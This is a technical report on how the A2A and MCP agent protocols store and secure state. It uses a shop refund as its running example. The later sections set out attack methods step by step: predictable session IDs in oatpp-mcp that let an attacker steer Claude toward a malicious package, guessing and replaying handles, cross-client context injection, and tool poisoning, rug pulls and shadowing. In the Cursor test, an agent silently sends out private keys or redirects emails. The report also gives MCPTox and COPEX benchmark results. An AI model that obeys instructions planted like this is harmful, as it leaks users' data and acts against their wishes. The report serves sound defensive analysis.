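MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, the manual for a commercial product, describes another use for the `referenceTaskIds` field, which is to bring in work from a different conversation. Follow-ups within the same conversation need only the `contextId`. When a request references a task, MuleSoft's broker, an agent that can pass work to other agents, adds that task's conversation to the new turn. The broker rejects the request if the task belongs to another user. Without this check, a task ID could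 bring one customer's conversation into another's.

Because finished tasks never change, the shop can trace each receipt to the request that produced it. But A2A doesn't record which receipt replaces which. If the billing agent issues a corrected receipt, it arrives as a new artifact with a new ID, ideally under the old name. The assistant has to track the current version because, according to the guide, the client decides which result is acceptable.

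### What a task's history contains

A task can include a history of the messages exchanged during the work. The client uses `historyLength` to limit how many of these messages the agent returns. Setting it to ten requests at most the ten latest messages, setting it to zero requests none, and leaving it out sets no limit. The agent may return fewer than the client allows. The setting affects only what the client receives, not what the billing agent stores or what its model reads.

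The history may also be incomplete, because the agent decides which messages to keep. It may leave out temporary progress notes and anything the two agents said before the task existed. Suppose they agree in direct messages that the shop will pay a £2 handling fee, and only then open the refund task. The task's history may not include the agreement, even if the billing agent still has it in memory. A shop that might have to dispute a refund should therefore keep its own copy of every message it sends or receives.

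### Following a task that takes days

A refund to a bank account can take days to clear. The assistant can follow it in three ways.

It can poll by calling `GetTask` from time to time. Every A2A agent supports this, and it works even if the shop's firewall blocks incoming connections. The drawbacks are delay and many requests that return nothing new.

If the Agent Card declares support for streaming, a client can hold a connection open and receive each change to a task as it happens. A client that subscribes to an existing task first gets the task's current state, so it can't miss a change between checking the task and subscribing. Several clients can watch one task, and the agent must send all of them the same events in the same order. A client that reconnects learns the current state but may have missed status messages sent while it was disconnected.

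The A2A specification is inconsistent about when a stream ends. Under its general rules, the stream closes when the task reaches a terminal state, and agents should keep it open during auth-required if the credential will arrive by another route. Under its section on the REST version of the protocol, the stream also closes at interrupted states, including auth-required. A client should therefore check the task's state rather than assume that a closed stream means the task succeeded.

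The third way is a push notification, which is also optional for agents. The shop registers a web address and a credential, and the billing agent posts each update to that address. The agent must try to deliver each update at least once, but it may send duplicates and may give up after repeated failures. The shop must verify the credential and check that it created the task.

Push notifications suit long jobs because neither side has to hold a connection open, but they still depend on the billing company's storage. Ghumare warns that the default task store in A2A's software kits is in memory, so a restart erases the tasks, along with any webhook registration kept only in memory. Both can be stored in a database instead. For a refund that takes days, the shop would do well to poll occasionally even if it has registered for notifications.

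### Memory that the caller cannot reach

A2A treats a remote agent as opaque, so the billing agent can keep records that no A2A request will return. The agent may use the `contextId` to organise its internal state, its conversation history or the text it gives its model. Pydantic's *fasta2a*, a library for building A2A servers, has separate stores for tasks, which it keeps in A2A's format with their status, artifacts and messages, and for conversation context, which can be in whatever format suits the agent. A client can request the tasks, but A2A has no operation for reading the conversation context.

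A2A 1.0 has eleven operations, which let a client send messages; read, list, watch and cancel tasks; manage its notification addresses; and fetch a more detailed Agent Card. The client can't delete a task, or read, edit or delete the agent's memory.

This makes mistakes hard to undo. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the billing agent that the kettle cost £300. A correction only adds a second message, and the first may stay in memory. If the billing agent later summarises the conversation, the shop can't check which figure the summary kept. Anything an attacker adds with a stolen `contextId` is hard to undo for the same reason. The next section explains that attack.

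According to MuleSoft's documentation, its brokers store each conversation under both the `contextId` and the identity of the logged-in user. A broker keeps roughly the latest 200 messages, for 24 hours by default and 30 days at most. All copies of the broker share this memory, so any of them can handle a follow-up.

The memory contains what the user and the agent wrote to each other but leaves out tool calls and their results. If the billing agent worked this way, it would still have its own statement that the refund went through, but not the payment system's response. To answer a later question about the refund reliably, it would have to look up the payment again.

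The memory can also fail silently. One common MuleSoft setup has two login steps, and putting them in the wrong order leaves the user identity empty, so the broker stores no conversation memory. The only sign is that a list of the conversation's tasks comes back empty.

MuleSoft set these limits itself, since A2A sets no retention period. A2A allows agents to expire old contexts, and recommends that they document how they do so and give users a way to request deletion. The request has to be made outside the protocol, such as through a form or a contract. The shop therefore needs to settle retention and deletion with the billing company before its assistant sends any customer data.

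### Two delegations

The billing agent may delegate the payment in turn, say to an agent at a card processor. It is then a server to the shop and a client to the processor. In MuleSoft's design, each broker that receives a request creates its own pair of IDs. For the refund, they might look like this:

| Exchange | Who creates the IDs | IDs | Who has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to billing agent | Billing agent | `ctx_A`, `task_1` | Assistant and billing agent |
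| Billing agent to processor's agent | Processor's agent | `ctx_B`, `task_2` | Billing agent and processor's agent |

The billing agent stores the link between the two pairs. Suppose the processor's agent needs the customer's new account number:

1. The processor's agent moves `task_2` to input-required and asks the billing agent for the number.
2. The billing agent looks up which task this belongs to and finds `task_1`. It doesn't have the number, so it moves `task_1` to input-required and asks the assistant.
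3. The assistant gets the number from the customer and sends it to the billing agent under `task_1`.
4. The billing agent passes it to the processor's agent under `task_2`.

Requests for approval can travel back along the chain in the same way, with each agent moving its own task to `auth-required`. The assistant never sees `task_2` and may have no indication that the processor has an agent.

When the customer comes back about the postage, the assistant reuses `ctx_A`. A MuleSoft broker in the billing agent's place would automatically reuse `ctx_B` as well, so the processor's agent could recover its earlier context even though the assistant has never contacted that company.

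Separate IDs keep each company's internal arrangements private, but they also split the record of the job. Ghumare advises developers to log their work under the `taskId` and `contextId`, which works well for identifying one exchange. To follow the refund from the customer's chat to the card processor, an investigator also needs the billing agent's mapping or a separate trace identifier that all three companies pass on. If the billing company lost the mapping in a crash, the processor could complete a refund while `task_1` was still marked as working. The IDs also don't show which customer a request is for, which the section on authority discusses.

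### Listing tasks

A2A 1.0 has a `ListTasks` operation and requires every server to return only the tasks the caller is allowed to see. The Model Context Protocol maintainers, by contrast, dropped their optional `tasks/list` method in July 2026.

*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind MCP's current design, explains why many MCP servers can't do the same without sessions. A server can give each task an unguessable ID and treat anyone who presents that ID as entitled to the task. But if it has no other way to identify callers, it can't tell whether two IDs belong to the same caller, so it can't list one caller's tasks.

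A2A avoids this problem by requiring the server to authenticate every request and check what the caller may access. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, ranks this among the three parts of A2A 1.0 that matter most for designing a security model. According to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, version 0.3 already supported listing tasks in two of the protocol's three message formats, and version 1.0 added better filters and made clear that the list covers only the authenticated caller's tasks.

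`ListTasks` lets the assistant filter tasks by conversation or status and returns up to 100 at a time, most recently updated first. Ghumare points out that a client used to lose its work if it lost the task IDs. MCP clients still have this problem, and Chang and McCaffrey advise saving every task ID somewhere that survives a crash.

The strictness of A2A's rule depends on how each agent separates callers, which may be by user, role, project or whole organisation. If the billing company gives the shop a single login, `ListTasks` can return every customer's refunds to the shop's assistant and still comply with the protocol. The shop would then have to keep the assistant from showing one customer another's refund. Chang and McCaffrey's objection doesn't apply to an MCP server that identifies its users. Such a server could have listed tasks safely, but MCP removed the standard method from all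 servers.

### The refund's records under MCP and A2A

The protocols also differ in what a client learns about a task's lifetime. An MCP task's `ttlMs` field gives the time after which the server may discard the task, or indicates that there is no limit. A2A tasks have no such field, so the assistant may discover that the billing agent has deleted an old refund task only when `GetTask` returns `TaskNotFoundError`. That error can also mean that the assistant isn't allowed to see the task.

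Some of the contrast in the table below arises because the shop runs its own order server, so its staff can open the database. If another company ran that server, the shop would have no more access to the server's private records than it has to the billing agent's. But the protocols also encourage different ways of handling state. An MCP tool receives its arguments with each call, and many tools need no memory of earlier calls. A2A encourages the remote agent to treat everything under one `contextId` as a single conversation and to draw on it later.

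| What is remembered | By whom | For how long | Who can inspect it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's chat, including tool results and the billing agent's replies | The shop's host | As long as the shop chooses | The shop | The shop |
| MCP: the return `ret_7k2p` | The order server | Until the server's expiry time | The shop, and the model through the server's tools | The shop, and the model if the server has a tool for it |
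| MCP: a task, if processing the return takes a long time | The order server | Until the server discards it, usually after `ttlMs` | The shop, and a client that has the task ID | The shop (a client can only request cancellation) |
| A2A: the refund task and receipt | The billing agent | As long as the billing company chooses | The billing company, and the shop through `GetTask` and `ListTasks` | The billing company |
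| A2A: the billing agent's memory of the conversation | The billing agent | As long as the billing company chooses (24 hours by default in MuleSoft's product) | The billing company | The billing company |
| A2A: the processor's task and memory | The processor's agent | As long as the processor chooses | The processor, and the billing agent for the task only | The processor |

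## Stealing, guessing and forging state identifiers

A server uses an identifier to find the stored data a request concerns, but it must separately check whether the sender has any right to that data. If it skips the check, anyone who guesses the identifier or steals a copy can use the data. If the client holds the state itself, as with `requestState`, a dishonest client can also forge that state.

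### A session ID taken from a memory address

A flaw in oatpp-mcp, which lets programs built with the C++ web framework Oat++ act as MCP servers, shows how this worked in MCP's older, session-based versions. *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025), by security researchers at the software company JFrog, explains the attack.

The affected servers used MCP's original web transport, from the November 2024 specification. The client opens a long-lived connection, and the server replies with a web address that contains a session ID. The client posts its requests to that address, and the server sends each answer to whichever client holds the open connection for that session ID.

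For the ID, oatpp-mcp used the location of the session's data in the server's memory. This produces a long, arbitrary-looking number, but programs often reuse memory after freeing it. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker opens and closes many sessions and writes down their IDs.
2. The victim's client connects. The server puts the new session in memory it has just freed, so the victim gets an ID that the attacker already has.
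3. The attacker posts a request under that ID.
4. The server runs the request and sends the answer to the victim, along with the answers to the victim's own requests.

The attacker never sees these answers but can influence what the victim's model reads. Most clients accept an answer only if its number matches one they expect. Many clients count upwards from a low number, so the attacker can send a batch of requests with low numbers until one matches.

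JFrog demonstrated this with Claude and a test server that recommended Python packages. When the user asked for an image-processing package, Claude recommended the malicious package the attacker had chosen, and the genuine answer was lost.

JFrog's *oatpp-mcp prompt hijacking* (2025), the formal advisory, rates the flaw as medium severity and lists no mitigation. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6515* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores it 6.8 out of 10 and classifies it as a use of insufficiently random values. The attack requires network access to a server that uses the old transport. The demonstration shows that the attack works, but does not show whether anyone has used it against a real system.

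JFrog recommends generating session IDs with a cryptographically secure random generator and at least 128 bits of randomness. It also advises clients to use unpredictable request numbers and reject any answer that doesn't match. The July 2026 revision of MCP closes this route by sending each answer in the reply to its own request. Servers that still use the old transport are exposed if their session IDs are predictable.

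### Guessing a state handle

When a protocol has no sessions, an attacker can target state handles instead. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this state handle hijacking. Suppose the order server creates the handle `ret_7k2p` for a customer's return, and a second customer obtains it and passes it to the `submit_return` tool. If the server doesn't check who owns the return, it will submit the first customer's return on the second customer's instructions.

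A handle is harder to guess when it has more possible values. Suppose there are *N* equally likely values, *k* of which belong to open returns, and the attacker never tries the same value twice. The first hit then takes (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1) guesses on average. For one particular return, *k* is 1, so the attacker needs about *N*/2 guesses on average.

The table compares three kinds of handle for a shop with 10,000 open returns:

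| Handle | Possible values | Average guesses to find one particular return | Average guesses to find any open return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential number from 1 to 10,000 | 10,000 | About 5,000 | 1 |
| Four random letters or digits, as in `ret_7k2p` | About 1.7 million | About 840,000 | About 168 |
| Random 128-bit value | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ | About 3.4 × 10³⁴ |

At 100 guesses a second, an attacker would find a particular sequential handle in under a minute and a particular four-character one in a little over two hours. Finding even one of the 128-bit handles would take about a billion billion years at a billion guesses a second. A real server should therefore use handles much longer than `ret_7k2p`.

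The formula assumes that every value is equally likely, so length alone does not protect an identifier. The session IDs in oatpp-mcp came from 64-bit numbers, but an attacker could collect the few values that the server was likely to reuse.

Error messages can also help an attacker guess handles. If a server gives one error for a handle that doesn't exist and another for a handle that belongs to someone else, the attacker learns which handles exist. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* forbids servers from revealing to a client that a resource exists if the client isn't allowed to access it. MCP's design advice is to tell the caller when a handle has expired. A server can do both if it first checks whether the caller owns the handle, and returns the same "not found" error to every caller who doesn't.

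### Handles that have leaked

Randomness stops an attacker from guessing a handle but doesn't help once the handle has leaked. Anyone who can read a chat log or a pasted conversation can copy a 128-bit handle from it as easily as a sequential number.

Model Context Protocol guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing data under both the user's identity and the handle. The server takes the identity from the verified login token, never from something the client wrote.

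Suppose the server saves the return under `customer481:ret_7k2p`. When customer 902 presents the stolen handle, the server looks for `customer902:ret_7k2p` and finds nothing. This defense works however the attacker got the handle. An expiry time also limits how long a leaked handle is useful, but an unexpired handle would still work if the server didn't check the owner.

This check depends on the login behind it. A server without a login can't tell callers apart and has to rely on random handles that expire. If the shop's assistant uses one account for all customers, every request reaches the order server as the same user, so the shop must keep its customers apart itself. The check also can't stop an injected instruction in the customer's own chat, because the resulting tool call carries the right handle and login.

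### Editing `requestState`

A client that holds `requestState` can try to change it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a tool that asks for confirmation before it deletes three files. The server records in `requestState` that it is at step 1 and which files it will delete. A malicious client changes the step to 2 and replaces the three files with a system file. The server then resumes after the confirmation step and deletes the system file, which nobody agreed to delete.

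Encoding the string in Base64 doesn't prevent this, because anyone can decode it, edit it and encode it again. The server needs a way to detect changes. One common method is an HMAC, a short code calculated from a message and a secret key:

1. The server writes the state as a message *m*.
2. It calculates the code *t* = HMAC(*K*, *m*), where *K* is a key that only the shop's servers have.
3. It sends *m* and *t* together as `requestState`.
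4. When the string comes back, the server calculates the code again from the message it received.
5. If the result differs from *t*, someone has changed the string and the server rejects it.

The client can edit *m* but can't calculate the matching code without the key. The Model Context Protocol requires this kind of protection whenever the state affects permissions, data access or the server's business logic. A server may leave it out only if tampering could do nothing worse than make the request fail.

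The client can still read state that is protected only by an HMAC. If the state is sensitive, the server can use authenticated encryption, which hides it and detects changes. In either case, every copy of the server that might receive the retry needs the right key. Körbächer also warns developers to check the HMAC before converting the string into program objects. In some programming languages, that conversion can run code hidden in the data.

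### Replaying `requestState`

An unchanged copy of the string still has a valid HMAC, so an attacker could try to send it again later, from another account or with a different request. To limit this, the specification recommends that the protected string also include the user it belongs to, a short expiry time and a description of the original request. That description can include a digest, a short fingerprint of the request's important arguments.

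Suppose the shop lets customers redeem a gift card, and the server asks for confirmation first:

| What the attacker does | How the server detects it |
|---|---|
| Changes the amount in the state | The HMAC doesn't match |
| Uses a string stolen from another customer | The string names a different user |
| Uses a string from last month | The string has expired |
| Attaches the string to a request for another gift card | The digest doesn't match the new arguments |
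| Sends the same valid request twice within a minute | The server has a record that it already redeemed this card |

The last row is different because every fact in the string is still correct the second time it is sent. The server can detect the repeat only if it has recorded the first use. Körbächer suggests putting a unique number in the string and storing that number once the server has used the string. All copies of the server must share this record and check and update it in one step. Otherwise, two copies could accept the same gift card at the same moment.

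This record requires some of the storage the stateless design was meant to avoid, but only for actions that must not happen twice. Looking up an order again is harmless, so the lookup tool doesn't need one.

An HMAC also can't prove that the user agreed to anything. The user's answer arrives under `inputResponses`, which the client fills in, so a malicious client can leave the state unchanged and answer "yes". A confirmation can catch a model's mistake if the host is honest, but the server still has to check that the logged-in user may delete the files.

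A leaked `requestState` string should be taken as seriously as a leaked handle. The client's software may copy the string into logs or records of tool calls, even though the specification forbids the client to read it. Körbächer notes that if the server lets anyone who presents the string continue the job, the string works like a password for that job.

### Headers and bodies that disagree

An attacker can also misstate which operation a request calls. Suppose the shop's gateway reads only the headers and lets an assistant look up orders but not issue refunds. A malicious client could get a refund request past the gateway by putting `lookup_order` in the `Mcp-Name` header and `issue_refund` in the body. The July 2026 revision of MCP therefore requires servers to reject any mismatch between the two.

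In the Model Context Protocol specification, the same rule covers arguments that a tool's developer chooses to copy into headers, such as a region or a customer account. According to the proposal behind these headers, a client could name a less secure region in the header while the operation runs on data from a more secure one, or name another company's account to get around a request limit.

The gateway still depends on the server to apply the rule. Older revisions have no such rule, so the specification advises gateways that make decisions from these headers to reject requests that specify an old version or none. A gateway must also decode any header that uses the permitted Base64 form, or it could miss a forbidden tool name. *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, by the network security vendor Tigera, argues that a gateway can safely block a request based on the header alone, but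 should also read the body before allowing a sensitive operation.

Checking that the header and body match doesn't stop an attacker who puts another company's account number in both. The proposal therefore requires servers and gateways to check such values against the logged-in user's permissions.

### A2ABreak's search for flaws in A2A

The flaws described so far arise when developers ignore a rule or good practice. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in the rules themselves. They built a tool, A2ABreak, to find attacks on A2A 1.0 that would work even if everyone followed the specification and turned on every optional safeguard.

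The tool works in three stages, with human checks between them:

1. A language model goes through the specification twice, once for definitions such as data fields and task states, and once for rules containing words such as "must" or "should". After merging the two lists and checking them against the text, the tool had 929 statements.
2. The tool uses these statements to build a finite-state machine, a map of the states an exchange can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Only 283 of the 929 statements described states or changes between them. The tool built six smaller maps, covering an exchange from finding an agent to finishing a task, and merged them into one with 37 states and 76 transitions.
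3. A language model searches the map for gaps, such as a sensitive step with no permission check. Each candidate needs a possible path through the map, a security goal that the attack breaks and a missing protection that would have stopped it. The tool then tries to refute each candidate by looking for a rule that already prevents the attack.

Five runs of the search produced 17 different candidates. The automatic check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand and confirmed 11, discarded one as a duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, the tool's precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%.

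The researchers also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws found, and a precision of 73.3% gives that score only if recall is 100%. But no one has a complete list of A2A's flaws, so the score can't show that the tool found them all. The reviewers were also the tool's developers, and an independent team might have judged some findings differently.

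For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map and asked it to find attacks under the same conditions. Two runs produced nine candidates, and all nine failed the checks, mostly because the model had overlooked a rule that prevented the attack. A2ABreak used the same model for its search, so its better results probably came from the map and the narrower steps. But the comparison is small, and stronger models have come out since.

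The researchers also tested the tool on 14 older protocols that experts had already mapped. It found 104 of the experts' 108 states and 210 of their 297 transitions, when a language model judged whether differently named items meant the same thing. But it produced 804 transitions in total, so most weren't in the experts' maps. The researchers attribute this to the tool including every behaviour in the text, while the experts' maps cover only the main ones. Even so, a flaw that depends on a missing or extra transition needs a careful check against the specification.

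One full pass cost about $41 in model fees, and each finding took a person about 15 minutes or less to verify. These are the 11 confirmed findings:

| Stage of the exchange | Finding | The gap in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | An agent can advertise skills it doesn't have |
| Discovery | Gap in the trust model for signing keys | A valid signature on an Agent Card may come from a key that the client has no reason to trust |
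| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | One client can enter another client's conversation |
| Task execution | Leakage after revocation | An open stream may continue after the client loses its access |
| Task execution | Gap in artifact integrity | A client can't reliably detect changes to an artifact that arrives in pieces |
| Task execution | Concurrent access | A task may change between a permission check and the action that relies on it |
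| Task execution | Unverified webhook address | An agent may send notifications to an address that the client doesn't control |
| Interruption | Wider authorisation than needed | A request for permission in the middle of a task can lead to excessive access |
| Interruption | Identity loss across several agents | Agents further down the chain can't tell who made the original request |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents can end up waiting for each other forever |
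| Interruption | No timeout | An interrupted task can wait forever |

### Cross-client context injection

In this attack, one client of an A2A agent uses a `contextId` to enter another client's conversation. Suppose a second shop also uses the billing agent, and someone there wants information about the kettle refund. Applied to the refund, the attack would go like this:

1. The first shop's assistant discusses the refund with the billing agent under `ctx_A`. The conversation now includes the order number, the expired card and the agreed amount.
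2. The attacker gets hold of `ctx_A`, perhaps from a log.
3. The attacker logs in to the billing agent with the second shop's own valid credentials.
4. The attacker sends a message with `ctx_A` and no `taskId`. A2A uses this combination to start a new task in an existing conversation.
5. The billing agent checks that the two identifiers are consistent. There is no `taskId` to conflict with `ctx_A`, so the message passes.
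6. The billing agent creates the task without checking who owns the conversation. It gives its model the first shop's history, and the answer reveals some of it to the attacker.
7. The attacker's message stays in the conversation. When the first shop's assistant later asks about the postage, the model may read that message and act on it.

The attacker never needs access to the first shop's tasks, so checks on those tasks don't stop the attack. It works only if the attacker has a valid `contextId` and the agent uses the conversation's history without separating its clients. Lotfi and colleagues showed that the attack is possible in a machine-checked model of the protocol and left tests against running agents for future work.

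### What section 13.1 already requires

Lotfi and colleagues argue that no rule in A2A 1.0 prevents this attack, because the authorisation duties in section 13.1 apply only to operations on tasks and leave the conversation around those tasks unprotected.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is worded more broadly than that. Section 13.1, which applies to tasks and "other resources", requires a server to check authorisation on every request and to limit results to what the caller may access. AGNTCY reads the section as covering every A2A operation, which would include sending a message. On this reading, the billing agent breaks the rule when it uses the first shop's history to answer the attacker, unless it has deliberately allowed the two shops to share a conversation.

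But a developer could easily miss this. Section 13.1's list of operations that need access checks includes listing, reading, cancelling and watching tasks, and managing their notifications, but not sending a message into an existing conversation. The section also leaves each agent to decide who may access what. The developer of the billing agent might check only that the second shop is allowed to send messages.

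The general duty in section 13.1 seems to forbid the attack in most cases, so the claim that the attack works under full compliance is probably too strong. The researchers rejected four other candidates because existing rules prevented them, and they could arguably have rejected this one for the same reason. The machine-checked model doesn't settle the question, since its result depends on how the researchers translated section 13.1.

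The proposed fix is still useful because it would make the duty explicit. The agent would record who created each `contextId` and reject anyone else unless the owner had agreed to share the conversation. MuleSoft's brokers already do something similar, storing each conversation under both the `contextId` and the logged-in user.

This works only if the user's identity comes from the login. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a system whose developers put the user's name in the `contextId`, which the remote agent reads to decide whose permissions to use. The developers say their design works because they run both agents. If an outside client could reach the remote agent, and the agent relied on the `contextId` alone, the client could impersonate another user by putting that user's name in it.

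### How A2A's maintainers responded

Lotfi and colleagues told A2A's maintainers about cross-client context injection and the loss of identity across several agents, and proposed fixes. They say the project's Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with them on the specification, but they don't report the committee's position on either finding.

The maintainers had already discussed the context problem in public. In March 2026 the GitHub user amit-raut reported it in version 0.3.25 of A2A's Python software kit, in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, and proposed an optional check that would remember the first caller to use each `contextId` and reject anyone else. An automated code reviewer pointed out that the first version of the check kept this record in memory, so after a restart an attacker could use the identifier first and become its owner.

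One maintainer, mikeas1, replied that A2A doesn't require a conversation to belong to a single user. Several people may have good reason to share one, so the kit can't impose the same rule on every agent. mikeas1 was open to making it easier for developers to add their own rules.

In April another maintainer, ishymko, explained that the kit for version 1.0 records who owns each task because it stores tasks itself. It stores nothing under the `contextId` and only passes the identifier to the agent. If the agent stores conversations under that identifier, its developer has to keep each user's conversations separate, and the kit provides the logged-in user's details for this purpose. In the same comment, ishymko reported fixing "a few bad patterns" in the project's sample code for connecting agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit. Developers often copy sample code, so its mistakes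 can spread to real agents.

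## Instructions planted in tool descriptions and tool results

An attacker can misuse the shop's assistant just by writing text that the assistant's model will read. Checks on handles and logins don't stop this kind of attack, because the attacker doesn't need to steal an identifier.

### Where a server's text enters the context window

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can supply text at several points. The table follows the July 2026 revision of the protocol. MCP leaves the user interface to each host, so the last column describes common practice.

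| Text from the server | When the model reads it | Whether the user normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, descriptions and schemas | Before any call, as soon as the host adds the tool list to the context window | Often only the name or a short summary |
| Tool results | After each call | Often a shortened version, or only the model's answer |
| Resources, such as files | When the host fetches one or a tool result includes one | Perhaps the file's name, but rarely all of its text |
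| Error messages from tools | After a failed call | Often not, if the model simply tries again |
| Forms for the user (elicitation) | Not necessarily, because the host can return the answer without involving the model | Yes |
| Prompts for the host's model (sampling) | When the host passes the prompt on | The user should review it first, but hosts differ |

A tool result can contain text, images and audio. It can also link to a resource that isn't on the server's resource list, so a person who reviewed that list may never have seen the linked resource.

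A host can't just delete everything that looks like an instruction, because legitimate servers send instructions too. A good tool description explains when to use the tool, and a good error message explains how to correct the call. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct its calls.

### A poisoned description

Tool poisoning means putting malicious instructions in a tool's description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published by a security company on 1 April 2025, described the first public cases. Suppose the shop connects its assistant to a free currency converter that an attacker runs:

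1. The host requests the converter's tool list. The description explains the conversion, but also contains an instruction to copy the customer's latest order into an extra argument called `note`.
2. The host puts the whole description into the context window. The shop's staff see only the tool's name.
3. A customer asks how much £30 is in euros.
4. The model treats the instruction as part of how the converter works, so it fetches the order from the order server.
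5. The model calls the converter with the amount and the order record. The attacker's server keeps the record and returns a correct conversion.

Invariant Labs tested this attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, using a tool described as adding two numbers. The agent read a private key for logging in to other computers and a file that can hold passwords for other MCP servers, then sent both to the attacker's server in an extra argument.

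Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even its expanded dialog left out most of the argument, so the user couldn't see the stolen key. MCP recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling it, which would have helped here if the user had read them.

### A description that changes after approval

A server can also behave well until someone has approved it. Security researchers call this a rug pull:

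1. The shop reviews the converter's description, finds nothing wrong and approves the tool.
2. Weeks later, the attacker adds the malicious instruction to the description.
3. The host's cached copy of the tool list expires, and the host fetches the new one.
4. The host puts the new description into the context window without asking for approval again.

The July 2026 revision still lets a tool list change over time, and a notice of the change doesn't require the host to ask for approval. An attacker's server can also ignore the rule against varying the list between connections.

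Invariant Labs recommends that clients store a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) of each approved description. This catches the change in step 2, but not a server that keeps the description and changes what the tool does.

Rug pulls resemble an older attack in which, as Invariant Labs points out, attackers upload harmless packages to public code libraries and add harmful code later. This has long been done with code, but the harmful part can now be a sentence in English. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, says that attacks through tool descriptions have no analogue in traditional software, which seems too strong for rug pulls.

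### One server's description and another server's tool

A poisoned description can also change how the model uses a tool on a different server. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. In the shop, it could work like this:

1. The assistant has access to the attacker's converter and to an honest email server.
2. The converter's description contains a false rule that all emails must go to a certain address for technical reasons.
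3. A customer asks for a copy of the refund receipt by email.
4. The model picks the honest email tool but fills in the attacker's address.
5. The email server sends the receipt to the attacker.

The attacker's tool never runs, so a log of tool calls lists only a trusted tool. In Invariant Labs' test, Cursor's agent sent emails to the attacker even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent didn't mention the change to the user, and it appeared only in the arguments of the email call.

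Rug pulls make this harder to detect. The converter can pass its review, wait, and then redirect emails without anyone ever using it.

### Hostile data from an honest tool

The fourth mechanism needs no malicious server at all:

1. An attacker places an order and writes an instruction in the delivery note.
2. The order server stores the note, as it should.
3. The assistant later looks up the order for a legitimate reason.
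4. The order server returns the record, including the note.
5. The model reads the note and follows the instruction, perhaps by requesting a refund for a different order.

This is the indirect injection described in the first section, arriving through MCP. Checking who runs the order server doesn't help, because the shop runs it and it works correctly.

Malicious instructions worded to work in a tool result may fail in a tool description. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) took instructions from InjecAgent, an older set of tests for injection through tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. The attacks succeeded at most 0.1% of the time on Qwen3-8b, a small open-weight model.

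The researchers' plausible explanation is that a tool result is usually the newest text in the context window, so the model is already deciding how to respond to it. A tool description is one of many that the model read earlier, so an instruction there must specify when it applies. The researchers' own poisoned descriptions included such a condition and a believable reason for the action. They succeeded against the same model 14.0% of the time, or 41.8% with its reasoning mode on.

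### MCPTox

Wang and colleagues built MCPTox from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. For each test, they added one poisoned tool to a server's real tools and gave the model an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. Calling the poisoned tool counted as a failed attack, because that would be easier to notice.

The tests covered 20 model settings, with some models appearing twice, once with reasoning and once without. The average attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. The attacks fell into three types:

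| Type of attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Changing an argument of a legitimate call, such as an email's recipient | 46.7% |
| A fake everyday tool whose description leads to a different, harmful call when the user asks for it | 36.7% |
| A fake background tool that adds a harmful call to an unrelated request | 26.7% |

The most successful type of attack resembles shadowing. The model still calls the tool the user wanted, so only one argument looks wrong.

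Models almost never refused the planted instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool directly, which is still unsafe.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. They have good evidence that reasoning makes models easier to attack, since turning it on raised the attack success rate for every size of Qwen3 they tested. Their evidence about model size is weaker because the rate did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, it was 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion.

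The exact percentages warrant caution. The paper gives a total of 1,348 test cases, but its counts for the three types add up to 1,497. The success rates also leave out invalid outputs, and the test checked only which call the model produced, not whether any damage followed. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a later benchmark of poisoned MCP tools, counts an attack as successful only if it has a real effect in a sandbox, such as creating a file or sending out data. It also records whether the model finished the user's task, since a user who gets the right answer has little reason to suspect an attack.

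### COPEX

The models in MCPTox are now old. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, changing only the model that picks the tools. Each model went through five scenarios for each of 25 attack types, and repeated every scenario three times, for a total of 3,375 trials across the nine models.

The average success rate was 64.4%, ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. This average isn't a measure of prompt injection alone. It includes attacks that the model can't see, such as one that redirects network traffic to the attacker and succeeded every time against every model. These are the results for attacks closer to the mechanisms above:

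| Attack | Mean of nine models | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description adds an unnecessary call | 51.9% | 40.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| A description changes the user's arguments | 43.0% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 93.3% |
| A tool result contains a malicious payload | 61.5% | 20.0% | 46.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| A file contains malicious instructions | 53.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |

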